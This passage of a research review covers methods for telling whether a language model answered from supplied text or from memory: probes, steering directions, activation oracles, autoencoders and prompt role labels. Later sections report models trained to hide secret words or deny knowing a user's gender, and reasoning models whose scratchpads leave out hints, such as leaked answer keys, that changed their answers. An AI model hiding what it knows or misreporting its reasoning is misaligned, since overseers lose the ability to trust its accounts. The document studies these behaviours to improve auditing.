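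Even if better data confirmed the scores, the method would detect only whether the page was probably in the training data, not whether the model took a given answer from the page or from memory. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this. A model can read an answer from a page it saw in training, and it can also answer from memory when the page is new. For example, an article about the Boardwalk published last week cannot be in the training data, but the model may have learned about the Oasis gig from older articles.

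### Probes trained on one source at a time

An auditor would do better with a classifier trained on answers whose source is known. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* trains one on examples that each have a single source, either a passage or the model's memory. To build these, the researchers first tested whether a model could supply a name that appears in a Wikipedia passage without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it could not, they left the name in and deleted a different one. The model then completed a sentence that called for the name.

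Probes trained on the model's activations scored up to 0.96 out of 1 at telling reading from recall. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.67, so wording accounted for part of the difference between the two, but not most of it.

When the researchers paired unrelated paragraphs with questions the models could answer from memory, the probe attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it was not just detecting that a paragraph was present. But when the unrelated paragraph happened to contain the correct name, the simpler probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex probe's fell to 0.54, close to chance.

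This suggests that the probe partly detects whether the name the model is about to write also appears in its context. That would explain its high scores in training, where only one group had the name in its context. It could also explain the probe's success on prompts that contradict the model's memory, like those used to train probes in an earlier study, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024). In such prompts, only the answer from the supplied text appears in the context.

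When the model could answer from memory and the page also stated the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the page. The researchers conclude that models usually use the page rather than memory. But a probe that detects matching names would give the same result, and the researchers had no independent record of each answer's source to check the probe's results against.

### The same words with different activations

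Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied cases in which the question and answer are identical token for token but the preceding text differs. For example, a model might answer "Paris" to a question about the capital of France after reading either a sentence containing that fact or a sentence about snow. The stored key and value vectors for the question and answer differ between the two cases because the model processed a different sentence first.

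The researchers copied these vectors from one run into the other, then asked the model where its answer had come from. In all four models, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters, every reply changed to match the run that supplied the vectors. No reply changed when they replaced the sentence itself after the model had answered. So the stored vectors for the question and answer carry information related to the source, even when the words are identical.

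The researchers also computed a direction for each layer by averaging the difference between runs with a supporting sentence and runs with an irrelevant one. They then pushed the value vectors along these directions while two of the models answered questions about false sentences, such as one naming Tokyo as the capital of France. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's to the remembered fact, despite instructions to use the document. Pushing towards the document, despite instructions to use memory, switched 85% and 73%. Random directions had much smaller effects.

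These directions clearly affect which source a model uses, but they may not show which one it used. A supporting sentence makes the answer available in the context, and the model probably also uses that answer, so comparing a supporting sentence with an irrelevant one can't separate availability from use. Afendulev and colleagues tried to separate them by keeping the document fixed and changing only the instruction about whether to trust it, but they conclude that this comparison doesn't isolate use either.

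### Copying and recall in competition

Reading and recall are easier to study when the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training, because they then lead to different answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, gave models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can continue by copying "Google" or recalling "Apple". GPT-2 small, an early model with 117 million parameters, favoured the copied word 96% of the time.

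The researchers used the logit lens to see which parts of the model raised or lowered each word's score. Much of the competition took place in attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Two of GPT-2's 144 heads accounted for about 70% of the total push against the copied word, mainly by lowering the score of "Google" rather than raising that of "Apple". When the researchers multiplied these two heads' attention to "Google" by five, the remembered fact scored higher than the copied word 50% of the time instead of 4%.

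Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study and found that GPT-2's top prediction was correct for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, although Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model already knew. The main findings held without the faulty prompts. In the larger Llama 3.1 8B, however, the mechanism was much less concentrated in a few heads. Turning the prompt's second sentence into a question weakened the copying, and changing the attention of the two GPT-2 heads had little effect for subjects that were rare in the original data. An auditor therefore can't assume that heads identified in one model, or with one kind of prompt, will reveal the source of an answer elsewhere.

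### A direction that sets reliance on the page

Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, looked for a single direction in a model's activations that controls whether it answers from the context or from memory. They gave the model a false statement, such as "The capital of France is London", and a question, such as "What is the capital of France?" They also instructed it either to ignore the context or to listen only to it. Only the instruction changed, so any difference in the activations came from the instruction.

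They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow both instructions, then searched for the layers where swapping activations between the two prompts reversed the answer. Layers 12 to 16 were enough. At layer 16, they trained a direction u so that swapping only the part of the activations along u would reverse the answer. They could then remove the instruction and set that part by hand:

h′ = h − (u · h)u + c·u

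Here h is the original activations and u has length 1. The first two terms remove h's component along u, and the last adds u back in a chosen amount c. Setting c to 6 makes the model answer from the supplied text, and setting it to −6 makes the model answer from memory.

Minder and colleagues counted a question as correct only if the model gave the right answer in both settings. The model scored 83% with the direction set by hand and 95% with written instructions. The ordinary version of the model, which was not trained on this task, scored 73% with the same direction. They also found similar directions in Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B.

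This is strong evidence that a single direction can control the choice in these models, at least on questions like these. Editing the direction worked best when the model could copy its answer straight from the page. There is also some evidence that models use the direction when nobody edits it. Across several versions of Llama, those that followed the instructions better also showed a larger difference along u between the two instructions (correlation 0.908), though this doesn't show that the difference caused the better performance. And because the researchers found u by telling models which source to use, it may represent the instruction more than the source. An auditor usually wants to know what a model does without such an instruction.

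### Purple grass

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* tests more directly whether unedited models use a signal of this kind. In its main task, the context contains a false claim about a colour, and the model then completes a sentence such as "The grass is". The high-authority version states that the grass is definitely purple, while the low-authority version presents this as an unverified rumour. Models follow the same claim far more often when it sounds authoritative.

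The researchers found the authority direction using prompts in which the context and the model's memory agreed, such as that grass is green. They averaged the activations for high-authority and low-authority prompts separately, then subtracted one average from the other. Because the context and memory supported the same answer, the direction could not simply represent a choice between two colours.

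Adding four times this difference to low-authority prompts in Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of answers that followed the context from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from high-authority prompts reduced the share from 90% to 6%. The direction can therefore steer the model, but edits this large may produce activations that would never occur naturally.

They therefore swapped values that had occurred naturally. For each pair of prompts, they measured how far the activations lay along the authority direction, then gave the low-authority prompt the value from its high-authority partner:

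h′_low = h_low + (z_high − z_low)s

Here s is the authority direction, scaled to length 1, and z is the amount of the activations along it. The rest of the activations stayed as they were. The researchers repeated the swap at eight layers and also ran it in the other direction. They reported the result as a gap closure:

gap closure = [(rise in the low-authority rate) + (fall in the high-authority rate)] ÷ (original gap)

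Each rate is the share of answers that follow the context. The gap closed by 68% in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping values along random directions closed almost none of it.

The paper describes this as reproducing 30–68% of the effect of authority, but its formula adds two changes together, so the result would be 200% if the two prompts fully exchanged behaviour. Suppose a model follows the context 90% of the time with authoritative wording and 10% with a rumour. If the swap moves these rates to 63% and 37%, the changes add up to 54 points, which is about 68% of the original 80-point gap. Halving the reported figures gives the average effect of each swap, which is about a third of the effect of authority in Qwen and 15% in OLMo.

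The evidence that authority itself is responsible is strongest for Qwen. In Llama, the effect was only 1.2 times as large as that of the best direction from a stricter set of controls, and in OLMo the difference was marginal. Swapping values along several directions at once in Qwen reproduced much more of the effect, but sets of directions built from shuffled authority labels often worked just as well. An edit can therefore change the answer for reasons unrelated to what researchers think the edited directions represent.

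### Does the signal carry over to other questions?

The researchers repeated the swaps on questions about what objects are made of. A direction learned from these questions closed 57% of the gap, compared with only 9% for the direction learned from colours and 4% for the best of eight control directions. On colour questions, the direction learned from materials also did worse, closing 21% of the gap compared with 74% for the direction learned from colours.

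The values transferred better than the direction did. When the researchers inserted values from colour prompts along the direction learned from materials, they closed 68% of the gap. An auditor may therefore have to find the signal's direction again for a new kind of question.

A third test used facts about countries and states. An authority direction learned from one set separated high-authority from low-authority prompts almost perfectly in the other, with an AUC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along it had almost no effect on the answers, so a direction that distinguishes authority well may still have little influence on what the model answers. The researchers changed only one layer at a time in this test, while the colour swaps covered eight, so a wider swap might have had more effect.

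### What an auditor would need

The experiments make three different claims about signals in a model:

| Claim | How to test it | What could mislead the tester |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can decode the signal | Train a classifier on the activations and try it on new cases | The classifier may detect something else, such as a passage's age |
| Researchers can steer the model with it | Set the signal by hand and see whether the answer changes | The edit may produce activations that never occur naturally |
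| The unedited model uses it | Swap natural values between closely matched runs | The swap may change something else, or work for only one kind of question |

An auditor who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer needs evidence for the third claim. Steering shows that a model could be made to rely on the page, which helps control it but doesn't explain what it did without steering. A signal that researchers can only decode could still flag answers for review, as long as someone has tested it on similar cases with known sources.

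The signal also has to show whether the model used the page. Measuring how much authority the model gives the page does not show this, although authority affects whether the model follows it. A model may treat a page about the Boardwalk as highly reliable and still answer "Oasis" from memory.

No published experiment discussed here tests for such a signal when the page and memory agree. An auditor could run this test by teaching a model some invented facts but not others, then giving it pages that state all of them. If the model answers questions about the untaught facts correctly more often than chance, it must be using the page. For the taught facts, the auditor could measure how much each answer depends on the page by replacing the activations for the name on the page with those from a copy of the page that gives a different name. The auditor would have to do this before the model reads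 the question, because Afendulev and colleagues found that later changes to the document had no effect on what the model said about its source.

A useful internal signal would predict how much the model's answer depends on the supplied page, for new facts and new types of question. Swapping the signal's naturally occurring values between runs with the same page, question and answer should also change that dependence, while swaps along random directions or directions built from shuffled labels should not. The auditor would need access to the model's weights, so for closed models only the developer, or someone the developer gives access to, could run the test.

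Even a perfect test might not trace every answer to a single source. A model may retrieve "Oasis" from memory and copy it from the page at the same time, when either alone would be enough to produce the answer. Removing only one would then leave the answer unchanged, and the auditor should record that both sources supported it.

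## Do tools that read activations report the model's knowledge or its prompt?

A probe outputs a number, and someone has to decide in advance what it should measure. Several newer tools produce sentences instead. A second language model (the describer) receives activations from the model under inspection (the target) and puts them into words. An auditor can then ask open questions, such as which band the target associates with the Boardwalk club.

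Suppose the target is processing a page about the club and the describer answers "Oasis". The target may have retrieved the band's name from its weights. The page may have named the band, and the activations could simply carry that name. Or the activations may have indicated only that the text was about a Manchester club called the Boardwalk, and the describer supplied the band from its own weights. The last possibility is hard to exclude because the describer usually starts as a copy of the target and has almost all the same knowledge.

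### How one model describes another's activations

In Patchscopes, the simplest of these tools, an auditor runs the target on some text, copies the activations of one token, and pastes them into the describer while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is ____". This needs no training if the target and the describer are the same model. Researchers usually paste the activations into each layer in turn, which makes 32 attempts with a 32-layer describer, and count the test as a success if any completion contains the answer.

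Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of every token in the text from one layer. It also trains the describer on questions and answers about activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers of this kind on about a million more varied examples. Some asked about the target's system prompt, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and others asked for the words just before or after the place the activations came from. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the software adds the target's activations v to the oracle's own activations h:

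h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v ÷ ‖v‖

The double bars stand for length. The formula rescales v to the length of h without changing its direction, so activations from different layers have comparable strength.

### A baseline that sees only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* tests whether tools that read activations reveal anything an auditor could not get from the target model's input. It evaluates Patchscopes and LIT on six kinds of fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. It compares them with a baseline in which the same model receives the target's input and the question as ordinary text, without activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

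| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral (8 billion parameters) | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

LIT tied with the text-only baseline on Llama 3, which shows that a describer could get this score without the activations. The score is therefore no evidence that LIT read the target's knowledge, though it doesn't prove that LIT ignored the activations. LIT did beat the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) and positions (0.66 against 0.59). Those gains could reflect information from the activations, but the grader scored only the first 20 tokens of each answer, which favours a describer trained to answer briefly.

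A describer from another model family did not work well, although it would be less likely to share the target's gaps and strengths. When trained to describe Llama 3's activations, Ministral got at most 20% of facts right in any category.

### Rebuilding the input from the activations

A describer never sees the target's text, but it might still copy from it if the text can be recovered from the activations. To test this, the researchers trained a separate model on 8.8 million web passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They then gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama 3 and asked it the same questions.

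Using text reconstructed from every token's activations, Llama 3 averaged 0.64 over the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT. With only one token's activations, the best reconstructions gave an average of about 0.31. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with an attempt at every layer and an average over 15 source layers, but about 0.10 with one source layer and one attempt. Activations therefore hold enough of the input for a describer to, in effect, recover the text (which researchers call text inversion) and answer from it.

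*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool based on text inversion. One model writes a reconstruction without seeing any question, and a separate model answers questions from that reconstruction alone. On activations from Llama 3.1, the method scored 0.62 out of 1 at recovering the gist and details of short texts, against 0.49 for the best earlier tool. Some of that gain may come from training towards the grader's preferences, because the same model supplied the training rewards and marked the results. More than a third of the best version's reconstructions were also highly repetitive.

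The written reconstruction is still useful to an auditor. If it mentions only "a club in Manchester" and the final answer is "Oasis", the second model must have added the band's name. If the reconstruction contains "Oasis", the auditor has to find out whether the target read the name in its prompt or recalled it.

### When the target and the describer know different facts

Invented facts let experimenters control which model knows what. The paper with the text-only baseline used made-up people with six attributes each: a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. The target, but not the describer, was trained on biographies of these people.

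In one version, the attributes matched what a reader might guess from the names, and LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. In a second version, the target was trained on shuffled attributes, and LIT was right 3% of the time. Its answers matched the original, guessable attributes better than the ones the target had learned. In a third version, the attributes were invented, and both tools scored zero on all six, although the target had learned them.

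The researchers then changed which model had learned the invented facts. The figures below are averages over the six attributes.

| Who learned the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0 | 0 |
| Target and describer | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Describer only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The bottom row is the most damaging result for the tools, because they did just as well when the target model had no knowledge of the facts. Guessing could have raised the scores in the last two tests, since each attribute had at most ten possible values and a describer that had learned the list could sometimes pick the right one. Patchscopes also had many attempts. But the describer was drawing on its own training whether it recalled the facts or guessed from the list. The top row comes from an earlier, harder test with more possible values.

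### Secrets in the weights and secrets in the prompt

Karvonen and colleagues replied to these findings by testing oracles on information that the target model had learned in training but that was absent from its input. They trained each oracle on activations from the original model, then applied it to copies of that model with a secret added, so the oracle could not have learned the secret during its own training.

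Unlike their other tests, Karvonen and colleagues' Secret Side Constraint puts the secret in the target's prompt, as a base64 instruction that the target follows without revealing. They say that none of their secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone, but any programmer can decode base64, so an auditor with the full prompt should be able to read the instruction. Success on this test shows that the oracle can report what the target worked out from its context, which is a different ability from reporting what the target's weights hold.

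| Test | Where the secret is | Oracle | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo: name a word the target hints at but never says | Weights | 21% | 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals |
| Invented people: name an attribute | Weights | About 14% for open models, 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5 | About 5% for an untrained describer |
| Secret Side Constraint | Prompt, encoded | 59% | 52% for the best earlier tool that reads internals |

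In a fourth test, the target model had learned to treat every user as the same gender and to deny knowing it. An oracle trained on only one of the three kinds of example identified the gender 91% of the time with the best training setting but 65% with the next best, compared with 50% for guessing.

The invented people are the closest match to the earlier experiment, and 14% is clearly better than zero. Part of the difference may be because the attributes were real things, such as pizza and mancala, that an oracle already has words for. But 14% is still low, since the targets themselves answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly. An oracle's failure to name a fact is therefore weak evidence that the target lacks it.

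*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) provides firmer evidence that oracles can read something the weights have added. The study used twenty secret words and gave every target the same prompts, such as "Hint me". It took activations only from the last ten tokens of the prompt, before the target had written a hint. Without those activations, the oracle's input would be identical for all twenty words, and it could be right at most 5% of the time. Four oracles, based on models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, named the right word 22% to 43% of the time.

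These targets are unusual, however, because training a model to build its conversations around one word probably leaves a much stronger trace than learning an ordinary fact does. A model that has stored the Boardwalk gig among millions of other facts will probably show no sign of it while reading a recipe.

### Realistic tests and identical words

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the published oracles on models without planted secrets. In one experiment, they gave the target a puzzle that either included all the necessary information or left some out. For example, the puzzle might state a swimming pool's length and width, or only its area. In both cases, they then inserted the same neutral words into the target's reasoning and gave the oracle the activations for those words.

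In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing. The activations probably did differ, since Afendulev and colleagues found that identical words carry traces of what came before them, but any such difference had almost no effect on this oracle's verdict.

Another experiment shows that a describer can draw on its own knowledge. Qwen models often withhold facts about subjects that the Chinese government censors, and the researchers asked an oracle what a Qwen model was hiding about three such subjects. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine answers with activations and in seven of nine without them. Nine answers are too few to show that activations made the oracle worse, but they show that it could give the expected answer without reading the target. The workshop version of the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant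 Tasks*, recommends a run without activations as a standard check.

The oracles did better at detecting artificial changes. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards a pirate theme, the oracle's output mentioned the sea and adventure before a reader could see any change in the model's text.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training and released a set of tests that includes identical words from different contexts. Their oracle scored 0.435 overall, up from 0.244, on a scale where 0 is chance. They also dispute one of the negative results, on detecting when a model gives an answer just to please the user. They found that oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides a useful signal in the probabilities. An older oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 on their version of the task but an AUC of 0.83.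 The tendency to answer "No" doesn't fully explain the earlier result, because Jakkli and colleagues had also measured AUC and found only 0.55 to 0.60.

In a footnote, the same paper reports that Bauer and colleagues trained a model on an oracle's tasks but gave it the target's text instead of its activations. It performed about as well as the oracle. This may be the most important comparison, because a model trained on the same tasks is a fairer baseline than an untrained reader. However, they ran it early in the project and don't regard it as strong evidence.

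### Oracles that learn to overlook a word

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle works worse if it has trained on the model under suspicion, contrary to what an auditor might expect. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained an oracle on each copy's activations.

In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a copy hiding a different word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a copy hiding the same word named it 35% of the time. Copies trained to refuse all requests for the word were harder for every oracle to read, and the gaps between oracles were much smaller.

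A probe could still identify the missing word in the oracle's activations, and undoing the oracle's training in some of its middle layers partly restored its ability to output the word. One plausible explanation is that a trace of "leaf" was in every training example, whatever the correct answer was, so the oracle learned to ignore it. On a model hiding both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and report "moon", and the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

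An oracle trained on the suspect model can mislead by reporting a fact from its own weights or by failing to report a fact that the suspect model holds. Training the oracle from an earlier version of that model, one that could not yet have learned the fact, reduces both risks. Such a version may not exist if the model learned the fact during its original training.

### How much confidence an answer deserves

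Oracles answer even when they have little evidence. Torrielli and colleagues compared several ways to tell their correct answers from wrong ones, using 6,000 cases for each oracle and method. The AUC measures how well each confidence score separates the two.

| Source of the confidence figure | Correct answers | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| The oracle states a number from 0 to 100 | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 |
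| Agreement among twenty sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probabilities over a list of the twenty possible words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 |

The oracles' stated confidence was useless, and one replied "100" almost every time. Agreement between repeated samples worked much better, and Bauer and colleagues found the same on a similar task. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 19.4% of the cases remained and 94.3% of those were correct, compared with 46.6% when they kept everything.

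The list of possible words gave the best results, but it includes the answer, as the answer options in a factual test do. It therefore can't help an auditor who doesn't know what the secret might be.

None of these methods identifies where an answer came from. In the secret-word task, a confident answer is probably a correct reading because the target's activations are the oracle's only source for the word. But on the Boardwalk question, an oracle that learned about Oasis in its own training could give that answer twenty times out of twenty without using the target's activations.

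### Descriptions trained to rebuild activations

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this by training two models together. One describes an activation h in words, and the other tries to rebuild it from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

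‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. Anthropic used the method in its checks of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When an early version replied in Russian to an English prompt, the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, which confirmed the problem independently of the tool.

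A description can help rebuild an activation without being true in every detail. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that a text about a historical dynasty may produce a description naming a king the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) measured this weakness. True descriptions won all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but against fluent versions of themselves with one, two or four false claims, they won only 56% to 64%, where guessing would win 50%. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, propose a different training signal that slows the growth of unsupported claims.

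The most recent tests include a case where the tool beats a text-only baseline. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 wordings, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the clues were in the text and Qwen had used them poorly. An auditor who wants to claim that a tool reveals something beyond the prompt should therefore use the strongest available model for the text-only baseline.

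Bazzani and Mossing also cite a study of whether such tools can predict how a model's behaviour will change after someone edits its prompt. The tools did no better than a model that read only the transcript. Removing a page and asking again is still a better way to find out whether an answer depended on that page.

### A worked audit

Suppose a company has trained an open model on its internal files and wants to offer it to customers. It asks an auditor to check whether the model has stored "Kestrel", the codename of an unreleased router. The model refuses to discuss unreleased products. The auditor first tries prompting, because in one of Karvonen and colleagues' three secret-keeping tests a prompt beginning "The secret is" worked better than an activation oracle. Prompting fails, so the auditor turns to an oracle.

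The auditor chooses an oracle trained on the original open model, which predates the codename. The auditor gives the target a question about the new router and asks the oracle for the codename twenty times. The numbers below are invented.

| Run | "Kestrel" in 20 answers | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Company's model, normal prompt | 16 | Little, because the full record of the prompt includes a memo that names Kestrel |
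| Company's model, memo removed | 9 | The memo explains part of the result at most |
| Strong model given the remaining text, no activations | 0 | The wording does not give the codename away |
| Original model's activations, same text | 1 | A target that lacks the fact rarely produces the answer |
| Oracle with no activations | 0 | The oracle does not supply the codename by itself |

The first row shows why the auditor needs a record of everything the target read, including text the scaffold added. Without that record, the auditor might have reported 16 out of 20 as evidence of stored knowledge. The relevant comparison is 9 against 1, because those two runs differ only in the target's weights.

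The twenty answers all concern one codename, so they are not twenty independent tests. The company's training could also have made the model associate routers with birds in general, without storing this name. The auditor can check this by training another copy of the original model on the same files with "Kestrel" changed to "Heron" throughout. If the oracle now answers "Heron", the target's training determines which name the oracle gives. Repeating the audit with several other codenames would show whether the result depends on this one.

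If the oracle had never answered "Kestrel", that would not have proved the codename was absent from the model. Before relying on a negative result, the auditor should plant similar codenames in a test copy of the model and measure how many the oracle finds. If it finds only 14% of them, as the open-model oracles did with invented people, its failure to produce "Kestrel" is very weak evidence that the model doesn't know the codename.

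## Can labels in the prompt and the model's own account identify the source?

In the Kestrel audit, the auditor found the memo only by checking the full record of the prompt. That check is much easier if the software labels each piece of text as it enters the run. The model's scratchpad, citations and answers to direct questions are unreliable evidence of its sources, although they would be even easier to use than labels.

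### How software labels text inside a run

OpenAI's harmony format, which its open gpt-oss models require, gives every message a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. A tool's messages carry the tool's name. The model's messages can also have a channel. According to OpenAI, the analysis channel holds the scratchpad, the final channel holds the answer for the user, and the commentary channel holds most calls to developer-supplied functions. Calls to built-in tools usually go in the analysis channel, so a grader cannot treat everything there as reasoning.

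Roles also rank instructions, with system messages first and tool messages last. They are an imperfect guide to where text came from. OpenAI (2024) described the user role as covering both people's messages and other data a developer wants to provide, so a web page pasted into a user message would carry the user's label. The role is still a more reliable guide to the source than the text itself, because the application sets it, not the model. If a search returns a page that imitates a developer's instructions, the log should still list the page as a tool result.

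Each retrieved passage needs its own label, since one search can return many pages. Simple scaffolds number the passages and separate them with delimiters, such as blank lines or opening and closing tags. In Anthropic's format, each search result has fields for its source, title and content. The developer fills these in, and citations repeat the source and title as entered, including any mistakes.

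Citation formats link parts of the answer back to these passages. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a system that divides an answer into blocks, each of which can hold a claim and its citations. A citation points to a range of pages in a PDF or characters in a plain text document. Anthropic says the system will not cite a document that was not supplied. This rules out invented references, but a valid citation shows only that the passage exists, and the model may still have written the claim from memory.

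### Grading a tagged transcript

This table shows an invented run on the Boardwalk question, with a label for each entry.

| Entry | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | System | An instruction to answer briefly and cite sources |
| 2 | User | The question about the Boardwalk |
| 3 | Assistant, scratchpad | The club was in Manchester, so the band may be Oasis |
| 4 | Assistant, tool call | A search for "Oasis first gig Boardwalk" |
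| 5 | Tool, web search, page title "The Boardwalk, Manchester" | A passage stating that Oasis played their first gig there in 1991 |
| 6 | Assistant, scratchpad | The band's first album came out in 1994, three years later |
| 7 | Assistant, answer | Oasis played their first gig there in 1991, three years before their first album on Creation Records (cites entry 5) |

A grader can split the answer into claims and find the earliest entry that contains each one, much as *LiveBrowseComp* did for search queries.

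| Claim | First appears in | Provisional source | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The band was Oasis | Entry 3, before the search | Memory, then confirmed by the page | Whether the model would have given this answer without the page |
| The gig was in 1991 | Entry 5 | Page | Whether the model also knew the year |
| The album came three years later | Entry 6 | Scratchpad, using one date from the page and one from memory | Whether the model subtracted the dates or remembered the interval |
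| The album was on Creation Records | Entry 7 | Memory | Whether the model recalled the company or guessed it |

The answer has one citation, but the cited page supports only the first two claims. A grader who credited the page with the whole sentence would miss that the other two claims rest at least partly on the model's memory.

The labels record where each piece of text entered the run, but they cannot show whether the model used it. Two models could produce this same transcript even if, had the page named Happy Mondays, one would have answered "Happy Mondays" and the other would still have answered "Oasis".

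Labels can also get lost when an agent saves a note about a web page and loads it later, so a careful log would record both that the model wrote the note and that the information came from the page.

A label in the prompt also doesn't ensure that the model gives the text the right weight. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a suggested answer to multiple-choice questions and attributed it to a professor, a friend or a dog. Three small open models moved towards the suggestion whichever source was named. Two of them did so even when told that the source was never right. Explicit warnings weakened the effect but didn't remove it. This fits the earlier findings that models have difficulty ignoring supplied text when told to.

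### Can a model recognise its own words?

*Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a memory test from psychology. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of words and had to repeat the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to make up the second. It then had to identify the second word as supplied or its own, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6.

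When the question came immediately, all six models recognised their own words every time. The researchers attribute this to the word still being in the context, where the model could look it up. But a model that claimed every word as its own would also score 100%, and the researchers found a bias towards that answer, so the supplied words are the better test. Llama 3.3 70B identified 94.4% of them in one version of the task and 100% in the other, while Gemma 3 12B identified only 47.9% in one version. Some errors arose before the question about sources, when models wrote a different word instead of repeating the supplied one.

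In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76.34% of the supplied words but only 38.46% of their own.

Guessing would give 50% on each, so the models did worse than chance on their own words. This suggests that they tended to label any word as supplied, which raises accuracy on supplied words and lowers it on their own. One version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified all of its own words in 376 of 400 runs. The two kinds of word were equally common, so overall accuracy was about 57.4%. Telling the models after each answer whether they were right brought the two figures to 56.50% and 56.68%, but overall accuracy barely changed. The results therefore reversed between the two experiments largely because the models favoured a different answer. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception and could distinguish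 the two kinds of word fairly well after the delay.

The models' confidence was no help in the delayed test, because it did not predict whether they were right.

All six models belong to the Gemma 3 and Llama families, which are well behind current systems. The researchers also left the context length at the software's default setting. If that default was short, the early pairs may have dropped out of the context before the questions began, and the models would have had to guess.

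An evaluator doesn't need to ask a model who wrote a word in a conversation, because the role labels already record it. The test is useful as a warning about agents that work for hours and must track which statements came from a user and which they made up. It does not show whether a model can distinguish a fact it read in the conversation from one it learned in training.

### Hints that scratchpads leave out

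Researchers can test a model's account more directly by planting a hint in the prompt. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the scratchpad acknowledges the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. These figures come from a summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which reports a similar test on twelve open reasoning models.

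Young used 498 multiple-choice questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A case counted only if the model switched to the hinted answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the scratchpad acknowledged relying on the hint. The rate for each model was

acknowledgement rate = (switches that the scratchpad attributes to the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted answer)

Across all the models, the rate was 69.7% (7,161 of 10,276). It ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and also depended on the hint.

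| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The answer key in the metadata most resembles the leaks that evaluators worry about in search tests. In about 30% of these cases, the scratchpad gave no sign that the key had affected the answer. A reviewer who searched transcripts only for admissions would miss these cases, but would find the key by also checking the supplied text.

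The absolute rates are uncertain. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more generous and that the model may have changed in the meantime. A second grading method, which began with a keyword search, raised the overall rate to 82.6% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 68.3% to 98.9%. It is easier to detect that a model mentioned a professor than that it relied on one. Some answers may also have switched for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case there was no influence to acknowledge.

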